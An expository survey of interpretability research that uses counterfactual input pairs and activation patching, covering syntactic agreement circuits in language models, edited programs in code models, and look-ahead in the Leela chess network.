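In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement to individual neurons in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plurals, the head carries the information to the last position, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb. Swapping the circuit's activations between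 the two inputs had 83% of the effect of swapping the subject. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

A model can rely on different components for the same behaviour at different points in training. At step 2,000, the model was already 99.0% accurate, but it relied mostly on two heads other than the one in the final circuit. That head had become the most important by step 18,000.

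### Whether different types of agreement share units

English also has agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this author", "these authors") and between a pronoun and the word it refers to ("himself", "themselves"). Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, asked whether language models handle all of these in the same place. They ran seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP's acceptability pairs. A unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. For each phenomenon, they compared each unit's size at the last token of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the 1% of units whose size was most increased in the grammatical ones, relative to the variation between sentences.

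The selection of units was stable. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the search on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%. When they randomly labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, about what chance would produce.

On average, different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other and 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Agreement types also overlapped in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more of their units for subject–verb agreement.

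The evidence that the models rely on these units is weaker. Setting a phenomenon's units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. Setting units to an average value instead lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. Much of the difference between selected and random units therefore depends on using zero as the replacement value. These tests also removed the units for one phenomenon at a time, and did not isolate the units that several types of agreement share.

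Acceptability pairs add a further ambiguity because the activations come from the end of the sentence, after any error. The shared units might respond to a failure of agreement without helping the model choose the right form. They may not be specific to grammar either. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others that changed only the meaning, and the units that responded had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, close to the lowest overlap between two types of agreement. CausalGym's format would allow a more direct test because it has templates for both verbs and reflexive pronouns. A researcher could swap the shared units' activations between "The farmer" and "The farmers" and check whether both "is" and "himself" change.

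### Computations that both inputs need

Swapping activations between "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" can't show how the model detects that a verb should come next, because both inputs should be followed by one. The scores don't measure this step either, since they compare only the two verb forms.

Finlayson and colleagues expected adverbs between subject and verb to make agreement harder, but in GPT-2 they increased the effect of changing the subject's number. Further analysis supported the explanation that an adverb signals an upcoming verb, which raises the probability of both the singular and plural verb forms but raises the correct one more.

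One precaution is to measure the total probability of the relevant verbs before intervening. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) does this for "is", "are", "was" and "were", and doesn't intervene if the total is low. Finding the components responsible takes another pair, which varies whether a verb is needed. For example, "The author near the senators" still needs its main verb, while "The author saw the senators" already has one. CausalGym has similar tasks, with pairs such as "While the lawyers lost the plans", which needs another clause, and "The lawyers lost the plans", which doesn't.

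### Templates that make position look like grammar

In every sentence built on the template "The [noun] near the [noun]", the subject is both the second word and the first noun. A model that only matched the verb to the first noun in number would always choose the correct verb, and patching would show a clear path from subject to verb. Testing with new words in the same slots can't reveal this shortcut, and CausalGym's test sentences come from the same templates as its training sentences.

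Sentences with different structures can separate the rules. These three come from Finlayson and colleagues:

| Input | Correct verb | First-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | confuses | Correct | Correct |
| The mother behind the cars | approves | Correct | Wrong |
| The friend that the lawyers | like | Wrong | Correct |

Changing the subject in such sentences, for example from "lawyers" to "lawyer", shifted the ratio between the verb forms more than a thousandfold on average, so GPT-2 does not use only the first noun. Changing "mother" also shifted the ratio, though less, so it does not use only the nearest noun either.

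A model could still combine several narrow rules. GPT-2's two layer patterns, one for adjacent subjects and one for separated subjects, would be consistent with this. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) similarly suggests that language models' errors may reflect specific patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule.

Some controls rule out fewer shortcuts than intended. In a small experiment on agreement, Sharma and colleagues trained transformers on sentences with up to three prepositional phrases after the subject. They randomised the number of each added noun independently, giving a crossed design in which subject and added nouns occur in every combination of singular and plural. Accuracy stayed between 99.2% and 99.4% however many phrases there were. This excludes the nearest-noun rule, but a first-noun rule would have been just as accurate because the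 subject always came before the added nouns. The result therefore doesn't confirm, as Sharma and colleagues concluded, that the model used no shortcut. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* uses deliberately ungrammatical prompts such as "There key near the boxes" to rule out positional heuristics, but "key" is still the second word and the first noun.

It is more demanding to test on constructions not used in the search. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) trains DAS on several constructions while leaving one out. Yao and colleagues found their circuit with prepositional phrases, then tested it on sentences with relative clauses, where swapping it had 80% to 89% of the effect of swapping the subject. They also wrote partners by hand for 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, where the figure was 82%. The natural sentences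 are better evidence against a positional rule because they don't follow a template. But the circuit failed when they added an adverb to the templates, so it doesn't cover agreement in general.

### Word frequency and token count

The singular and plural forms of a noun differ in frequency, and so do the two verb forms. Early in training, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied gave the singular verb the higher probability whatever the subject. Such a model would be right about half the time if each sentence in a balanced set were scored separately. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, and on that measure no model had reached 2% by step 512. CausalGym balances the two directions by including each training pair twice, the second time with base and source swapped.

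A neuron that seems to handle agreement might only register that certain words often occur together. Mueller and colleagues tested this with phrases such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", in which the first word strongly predicts the second. Almost none of the 30 neurons with the largest effects on these phrases were among the 30 most important for agreement, so common word pairs probably don't explain their results.

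Token count matters because patching copies activations between positions. If a plural noun takes two tokens and its singular takes one, every later word is one position further along in the plural input. Matching the inputs by region sends the patch to the right word, but the positions still differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching every position in a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, but only when the two inputs have equal length and aligned positions.

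Yao et al. and Mueller et al. both solved this by using only nouns and verbs that take one token, which limited their vocabulary to very common words. Mueller et al. also had to leave out the multilingual model XLM-R, because it splits so many nouns and verbs, and to work with languages that are well represented in the training data. For structures with few usable sentences, they made extra versions with shorter, more common words such as "cats" and "see", and got results consistent with those from the original words.

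Nonsense words would remove cues from meaning and familiar phrases, but a tokenizer will usually split an invented word into several tokens, which brings back the length problem. Grammatical sentences made of unrelated real words avoid this problem. Gulordava and colleagues included such sentences in an agreement benchmark in 2018, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues excluded them when they used the benchmark to check their BLiMP results. It is therefore unknown whether the units they found would respond as reliably to meaningless sentences.

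### The second noun

Because both members of a CausalGym pair have the same second noun, patching misses any component that responds only to that noun's number. Yet models sometimes make the verb agree with that noun instead of the subject. By the end of training, the larger Pythia model in the study by Yao and colleagues got 94.8% of pairs right, and all its errors occurred when the second noun and the subject differed in number. Finlayson and colleagues found that, for a given subject, GPT-2 favoured the correct verb more strongly when the second noun matched the subject in number.

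Crossing the two numbers gives four inputs:

| Input | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are |

Yao and colleagues balanced the second nouns across their pairs, which keeps the results from depending on one combination. But the second noun stayed the same within each pair, so the swaps couldn't locate the components that respond to its number. To find those components, a researcher would patch between "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". The correct verb is "is" in both, so any shift towards "are" measures interference from the second noun. CausalGym's format excludes this pair because it requires the two inputs to have different correct continuations.

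## Edited programs as counterfactual inputs

Software can do much of the work of checking an edited program, whereas researchers rely on templates and speakers' judgments to decide whether an edited English sentence is grammatical. A parser checks the program's syntax, and a type checker looks for operations applied to the wrong kind of value. The biggest advantage is the interpreter, which runs the program and computes the answer that the network should give after the edit.

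This Python program prints 8:

```
b = 8
j = 3
q = b
z = q
print(z)
```

The table shows what the program prints after each of four edits, and what a network would answer if it repeated the first number in the program.

| Edit | Correct output | First-number shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Rename `b` to `c` throughout | 8 | 8 |
| Swap the first two lines | 8 | 3 |
| Change 8 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
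| Change `q = b` to `q = j` | 3 | 8 |

Renaming a variable or reordering independent lines preserves the program's behaviour, so these edits test whether the network relies on features that shouldn't matter. They are less useful for patching, because if the network answers both versions correctly, there is no change in output to trace. Changing a value or a binding (what a name refers to) alters one known fact, and patching between the two versions can show where the network carries that fact. Some edits of each kind fail to expose the shortcut. It still gives the right answer when `b` is renamed or 8 is changed to 5, but swapping the lines or changing the binding exposes it.

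Even a simple renaming can change a program's behaviour. If the researcher renames `b` to `j`, which the program already uses, the result parses and runs but prints 3. Running the program reveals the mistake here, but wouldn't if both variables had started at 8. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike, so researchers prefer edits that preserve behaviour by construction. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, uses eight such edits to Java code, including renaming and restructuring loops. It renames only one identifier per program to limit the change.

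Evidence is mixed on how robust models are to these edits. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues, who found that changes to names and formatting made code generation less reliable, and Ahmed and colleagues, who found that models kept their predictive ability after renaming and reordering. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents are also sensitive to the structure of the surrounding code, and that the same model's robustness ranking can change when it runs inside a different agent.

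### Following a value through a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs like the one above. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that queries the value of one variable. The answer is one to four steps back along a chain of assignments, and other chains act as distractors. The trained network answered over 99.9% of test programs correctly.

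For each program, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain and patched activations from the edited program into the original. A patch succeeded if the network's top answer became the new digit. Every assignment has the same four-token format, so changing a digit doesn't shift the other tokens.

The patches revealed two routes for the digit. When the answer was on the first line and more than one step away, the digit went straight to the end of the program in an early layer. In other programs it mostly moved along the chain of assignments. With `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, for example, it passed from the 8 to the `b` on the right of the next assignment, then to the `q`, and finally to the queried `z`. The evidence is weaker for four-step programs, where the patches could not trace the digit past the second step.

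The direct route is left over from an earlier stage of training. The network first reached 56% accuracy largely by answering with the number on the first or second line, which often worked because the program generator tended to start long chains early. It later learned to follow chains but kept the first-line shortcut. At the end of training, patching the shortcut's position still succeeded over 80% of the time when the answer was on the first line. The same edit therefore tests different mechanisms depending on which line contains the digit. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Wu and colleagues excluded first-line programs when they studied the general mechanism further.

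They also looked for separate parts of the residual stream that hold numbers and variable names. Using classifiers, they selected 10 principal components that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only these components between the original and edited programs succeeded 92.17% of the time for numbers and 87.08% for names. They chose the components without training on the network's output after a swap, so the objection that the method created the link itself applies less to this result than to a DAS score.

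The whole mechanism may be specific to these programs. The shortcut came from a quirk of the generator, and a model trained on ordinary code may have learned neither route.

### Several edits to one docstring

Researchers can learn more by editing several parts of the same prompt. Early work on a four-layer transformer did this with Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. Suppose a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring has so far described `load` and `size`. The model should predict `files` next. The researchers used three corruptions:

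- Replacing `files` in the function's definition showed that two heads in the last layer copy the answer from there.
- Replacing `load` and `size` in the definition showed that earlier heads carry the name `size` to the position of `files`.
- Replacing `load` and `size` in the docstring showed that one of these earlier heads has a second job. It also carries `size` from the docstring to the end of the prompt, where the copying heads use it to find the argument that comes next.

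The researchers ruled out line counting as a shortcut by adding extra arguments to the definition, but this made the prompt stranger, and accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%. Eight heads on their own reached 42%, compared with 17% for guessing.

Python doesn't check docstrings, so running an edited program can't show whether the edit is valid. In the last two corruptions, the docstring describes arguments that the function doesn't have. The researchers once replaced `param`, the keyword that introduces each argument in the docstring, with `arg`, and got confusing results because the model treats `param` specially.

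### Changing the number of open brackets

Bracket depth is another fact that a researcher can change precisely. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why language models close the wrong number of brackets. They gave seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, a comment asking for a number to be printed, followed by an unfinished line of code:

| Unfinished line | Correct next token |
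|---|---|
| `print(819` | `)` |
| `print(str(819` | `))` |
| `print(str(str(819` | `)))` |
| `print(str(str(str(819` | `))))` |

Each sub-task had 350 training prompts, 150 for choosing settings and 150 for testing, all with random three-digit numbers. Every model scored at least 99% when the answer was one or two brackets. The harder sub-tasks gave very different results:

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
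|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

The models' tokenizers have a single token for each answer, and only that token counts as correct, although an interpreter would also accept four brackets written as two tokens of two. This probably has little effect on the scores, since Rai and colleagues found that a model that starts with a shorter token rarely finishes correctly.

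They used counterfactual prompts to find a circuit for each sub-task, as a baseline for their main method. Starting from prompts that the model got right, they replaced one single-bracket token with a double-bracket token and sometimes changed the number as well. For example, `print(str(691` could become `print((str(691`, which needs three closing brackets instead of two. They kept an edited prompt only if the model scored its new answer above the old one, but relaxed this condition when no prompts met it. They then patched attention heads from the edited prompt into the original and gave each head the score

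$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r') - P_{\text{clean}}(r')}{P_{\text{clean}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(r) - P_{\text{patched}}(r)}{P_{\text{patched}}(r)}\right]$$

where r is the original answer and r′ the new one. If a patch raises r′ from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers r from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5. The score can exaggerate changes in very small probabilities. Raising r′ from 0.001 to 0.011 adds 5 to the score, although the probability has risen by only one percentage point.

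The edit is useful because it adds a bracket without adding another `str`. In the four templates the two increase together, so a head that counted `str` would appear to count brackets. Extra brackets around a single argument also don't change what Python prints. But the edit introduces a double-bracket token that programmers rarely have reason to write there, and a head might respond to that token instead of to the depth. Comparing `print(str((691` with `print(str(str(691` would help, because they have the same depth but different tokens.

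Rai and colleagues could not patch between correctly answered prompts where a model always failed, and those failures most needed explaining. For their main analysis, they therefore took what each attention head and MLP neuron adds to the residual stream at the last token and converted it directly into scores for the four possible answers. They counted a component as accurate on a sub-task if it scored the right answer highest at least 70% of the time. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate on one sub-task, six on two and one on all four. That head, in layer 30, was almost 100% accurate on every sub-task, while the full model averaged 96%.

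Most components were much less selective. For example, one CodeLlama neuron can promote the single closing bracket or the group of four, depending on the sign of its activation, but whenever it promotes the group of four it also promotes the group of three. Rai and colleagues concluded that models fail because such unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones, which they call failure by interference.

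To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying five heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to 100% on three brackets, and amplifying ten raised it to about 100% on four. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to general coding ability. HumanEval scores changed from 30.48% to 29.87% for CodeLlama, from 10.36% to 10.97% for Pythia, and from 11.58% to 17.07% for Llama 2.

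The heads found by patching were poorer candidates for amplification, especially in small models. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five of them from earlier positions to the ten most reliable heads cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. A head can therefore be important for the task and still lower accuracy when amplified. The models also have spare capacity. In Pythia, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%.

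These results show that the right answer is available in a few heads and that giving those heads more weight is enough to fix the output. They are weaker evidence for interference, because amplifying heads that promote the right answer should help no matter what caused the error. Weakening only the unreliable components would be a more direct test. Interference also doesn't account for GPT-2 Small, which has about as many accurate heads for four brackets as GPT-2 Medium. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit of amplification. People seldom write `str(str(str(819)))`, and a head that is perfect on such lines may be less reliable on ordinary nested calls.

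### Edits that make a model predict the wrong type

Real programs avoid the artificiality of templates but are harder to edit cleanly. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, used Python and TypeScript code from GitHub. Type annotations are optional in both languages, and the model's task is to fill in a missing one. For each of five models, they started with programs where the model predicted the type correctly and applied random edits until it got the type wrong. The edits rename a variable or a type, give a built-in type a new name, or delete another annotation. They used parsing tools to ensure that each renaming changed every occurrence. In one case, renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` made a model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

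They then calculated a steering vector for each layer, which is the average difference between the activations on the original and edited programs:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-) \in D}\big(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\big)$$

Here p<sup>+</sup> is the original program, p<sup>−</sup> is the edited one, D is the set of pairs, and A<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ on the last token before the prediction. Adding these vectors to five adjacent layers corrected 50% to 60% of errors on new TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Vectors from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python, and vice versa. Lucchetti and Guha concluded that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which the edited programs fail to activate.

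The support for this is much stronger for some edits than for others. An earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), compares the vectors with random ones in a one-billion-parameter model. On Python programs with renamed types, steering corrected 90% of errors and a random vector 10%. With renamed variables, the figures were 24% and 17%. The pairs were also far from minimal, with an average edit distance of 74 in Python and 327 in TypeScript, so the vector may partly represent how unusual the edited code looks. Because the researchers kept editing until the model failed, we can't tell from their data how often renaming causes errors.

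The type checker showed that some predictions counted as errors were valid but less precise, such as `any`, which accepts every value. Steering tended to be less successful for combinations of model and edit where more of the "wrong" types passed the checker (a correlation of −0.69). Deleting an annotation doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it can make more answers acceptable.

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* reports that a single direction in the residual stream mediates whether two code models generate correct code, and that steering along it can make their code either more or less likely to be correct. This may not hold for every method of finding such a direction, because *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* cites work by Tahimic and Cheng in which features that predict correctness don't necessarily steer it.

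### Changing what the commands mean

Researchers can also create a counterfactual by leaving every program as it is and changing what the language's commands mean, which has no equivalent in ordinary English. Jin and Rinard (2023) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* with Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. They trained a model to write Karel programs from five examples of the grid before and after the program runs, and 92.4% of its programs were correct. As the model wrote each command, they used probes on its activations to read the robot's position and direction, and whether it faced an obstacle.

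The activations might have contained only the starting grid and a list of commands, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from them. To check, the researchers gave the commands new meanings, re-ran the same programs and trained new probes to predict the new positions from the old activations. If the activations held only this information, the new probes should have done equally well. One version swapped the meanings of left and right turns, and the other changed every command, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example. The scores below combine the probes' accuracy on the three properties.

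| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the model represents the robot's state. But the larger drops are hard to interpret because the new positions may be harder to predict. In the original language, two of the five commands only pick up or put down markers, whereas with all the meanings changed, every command turns or moves the robot. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but the drop is then only 1.7 to 5.9 points. Some of that drop could come from the example grids in the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. The experiment also can't show whether the model uses information about the robot's state to write its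 programs, because it never alters the model's activations.

### Unfamiliar names

Renaming a variable changes how the code looks and also removes a cue. Variables called `config` often hold dictionaries in human-written code, so a model that uses the name is relying on real evidence. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of replacement: a name suggested by a language model, the placeholder `VAR_0`, and a random string of letters and digits. All three preserve the code's behaviour, but only the first is likely to resemble ordinary code. If a model fails with the random string but succeeds with a natural, uninformative name, the string's strangeness probably caused the failure. If it fails with both, it probably needed the original cue.

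Names can also conflict with what the code does, such as when a variable called `count` holds text. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses residual-stream patching to study how models reconcile competing sources of a program's meaning. It warns that the usual cautions about choosing prompts for patching matter especially for code.

Switching between programming languages changes far more at once. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) looks for components that make code models write Rust, C# or PHP. One of its methods adds the average difference in activations between languages to the model's activations on a Python prompt. The paper calls a circuit specific only if the intervention has a large enough effect and shifts the output towards the intended language. The second condition excludes large effects in the wrong direction.

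### Edits that shift token boundaries

Renaming a variable can misalign a patch just as changing a noun can, but in a program the misalignment grows with each use of the name. If a one-token name becomes three tokens long, everything after its first occurrence moves by two positions and everything after its second by four. Changing a number can also misalign a patch, because CodeLlama and Llama 2 split numbers into digits, so 100 is one token longer than 99.

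The studies above avoid this in different ways. Wu and colleagues used a language in which every assignment has four tokens, and chose patch positions by their place in the chain of assignments. Rai and colleagues replaced one bracket token with another. Lucchetti and Guha compared activations only at the last token before the prediction, which plays the same role in both programs even when the text before it differs. This allows the use of real code, but it can't show how information reached that token. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) handles ordinary prompts of different lengths by keeping the model's response the same in both runs and patching at matching positions within it. This approach would also suit programs followed by a fixed explanation or answer.

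## Searching for legal board edits in chess

Token boundaries are not a problem in chess because Leela has one input position for each square, so adding or removing a piece never shifts the rest of the input. The difficulty is finding an informative edit. Many small changes to a board leave the best move unchanged, and others make it a bad move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the destination square. The rules of chess also help less than an interpreter does for code, because they determine which moves are legal on the edited board but not which one is best.

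Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether Leela, a chess network, looks ahead, meaning that its choice of move depends on an internal representation of later moves. They automated the search for board edits. For each position, they generated a few hundred edited boards and used two networks to choose one: Leela's policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a much weaker chess network.

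### Choosing the puzzles

The search started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess. Each has one winning first move and a listed line of best play for both sides. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

The weak network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in Leela. Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

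- The weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less, so the puzzle was hard.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, so it solved the puzzle.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained (2.5% of the original set). *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) describes the same dataset with stricter thresholds for the weak network (5% for the first move and 70% for the reply).

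Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela gets wrong because they would not have known which line to look for inside the network. A puzzle has one correct line but many incorrect ones.

### From hundreds of edits to one

The search for an edited board then took six steps:

1. Generate candidates, each with a single change. The change adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves any other piece to an empty square.
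2. Discard illegal positions, using a static check that can miss unreachable ones.
3. Keep only edits that bring Leela's probability for the old best move below 10%.
4. Discard edits that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2.
5. Discard edits that improve the player's position by more than 0.1, measured as Leela's estimated probability of winning minus its probability of losing.
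6. From the remaining edits, choose the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

Step 6 measures the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)\ln\frac{P(m)}{A(m)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m Q(m)\ln\frac{Q(m)}{A(m)}$$

Here P(m) and Q(m) are the weak network's probabilities for move m on the original and edited boards, and A(m) is their average. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

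Steps 3 and 4 look for edits that affect Leela much more than the weak network. Leela's probability for the best move must start at 50% or more and end below 10%, a fall of at least 2.2 in log odds. The weak network's log odds may fall by at most 0.2, which would take a move from 5% to about 4.1%. Step 5 removes edits that make the old best move less likely only by creating a better one, such as moving the opponent's queen to a square where the player can take it.

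Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by looking at examples and did not adjust them based on the patching results. But step 3 uses Leela's own evaluation to decide whether the old move has become bad, and no conventional chess engine checks it. For some edits, the procedure may therefore wrongly count a winning move as bad. Patching would still trace the effect of such an edit, but the effect would partly reflect Leela's error.

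### The third move's square

In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, Black takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. The chosen edit is on h6. Jenner and colleagues patched the activations for each square in each layer, one at a time, from the edited board into the original. Patching h6 had the largest effect in early layers, h4 became important in middle layers, and g6 dominated in late layers.

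The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the edited square and the first move's square, averaged only 0.55. Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for Leela's value network, which estimates the chances of winning and shares most of its layers with the policy network.

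The early and late peaks are expected because only the edited square differs in the input, and Leela scores each move from the final activations of the move's start and end squares. The architecture does not require the middle peak.

The figure of 1.88 depends on how the edits were selected. Replacing all 64 squares in a layer would reproduce the run on the edited board, and the edits were selected so that this run lowers the log odds by at least 2.2. Random edits would probably have much smaller effects. The contrast between squares is more informative, because the filters use only the networks' outputs and don't directly favour any square.

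The search criteria may still indirectly favour edits that affect the third move's square. If the first move works only because of the third, an edit that ruins the first move without affecting the weak network will often do so by spoiling the third. In the example, h6 is on the same file as h4, where the rook must land. A test of look-ahead needs edits like this, but they also make the activations at the third move's square especially likely to differ between the two boards. A stricter comparison would use squares equally exposed to the edit, such as others on the same file or diagonal. Some edits also have side effects, such as creating or breaking a pin.

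### Which findings depend on edited boards

Jenner and colleagues also patched attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, which control how much information moves from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one for information moving from the third move's square to the first move's square.

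To test this link, they set that one weight to zero on the original board. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This is an ablation and uses no edited board. Other parts of the case for look-ahead don't use one either:

| Finding | Method | Uses an edited board? |
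|---|---|---|
| The third move's square matters more than other squares | Patching squares | Yes |
| L12H12 matters more than other heads | Patching heads | Yes |
| L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's | Ablating one attention weight | No |
| Some heads help to work out the consequences of the third move | Ablating groups of attention weights | No |
| Activations contain the location of the third move | Probe | No |

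The fourth finding concerns heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads in the network. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square, except back to the square it came from. Leela could still represent the move, but these heads could no longer pass on its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The experiment used only puzzles longer than three moves, so that the third move had consequences to work out.

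The probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Such high accuracy is possible partly because the opponent's replies in these puzzles are nearly forced. If the opponent had several good replies, the best third move would depend on which one they played.

These results support the patching experiments because an unsuitable edit can't have produced them. But they come from the same selected puzzles, and setting attention weights to zero may create internal states that don't occur in ordinary play.

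### What the weak network filters out

The weak network is there to rule out simple explanations. If an edit barely changes its output, the heuristics that the two networks share probably don't explain Leela's response. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this method could help generate altered inputs in other domains, since it requires only a weaker model.

But the weak network can also lack heuristics that don't involve look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could store far more patterns, including some that span several moves. For example, it might recognise the combination of a knight that can be sacrificed on g6 and a rook that can reach h4. An edit on h6 could break that pattern, and activations at h4 could be part of how Leela detects it. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Repeating the search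 with filter networks of several sizes would at least show how far the results depend on using one very small network.

Selection also changed the mix of puzzles. The first and second moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles but in 83% of those kept. In most of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that such sacrifices are hard for the weak network, so more of them pass the difficulty filter. The requirement for a predictable reply may also contribute, because capturing the piece is often the obvious reply.

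Most of the effects were weaker where the two squares differed. The result reversed for L12H12, where removing the link from the third move to the first had less effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights. The head may do something else in these positions. The averages for all 22,500 puzzles therefore mainly describe sacrifices and may not apply to ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

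### Splitting the puzzles by pattern

Cruz divided the puzzles further by numbering the squares where successive moves land, in order of first appearance. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Using the same method of editing boards, Cruz found large differences between the patterns:

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of the third move's square | Heads that stand out |
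|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third move lands elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | Each move lands on a different square | Intermediate | None |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that made the reply | Smallest | None |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Same square as the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73 for puzzles in the 112 group, the largest effect of any head in any of these groups. Its effect was much smaller in the other groups, so L12H12 is better described as a head Leela uses for one common kind of tactic than as a general look-ahead mechanism. In the 123 group, the information may travel through several heads whose separate effects are too small to stand out.

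L12H12's link from the third move to the first mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more active in puzzles that don't. An average over a dataset therefore also depends on what share of its puzzles end in mate.

Probes could often recover where the opponent's move would land, but Cruz found no pattern in which patching that square had a strong effect of its own. This may be because, as Jenner and colleagues suggest, removing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move look worse.

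### Looking five and seven moves ahead

In five-move puzzles, the fifth move's square had effects similar to those of the third move's square. Its importance depended on how the last three moves related to one another. It was large in 11223 puzzles (where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move), moderate in 11234 puzzles and small in 11233 puzzles, the same order as for 112, 123 and 122 puzzles. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, L12H12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square.

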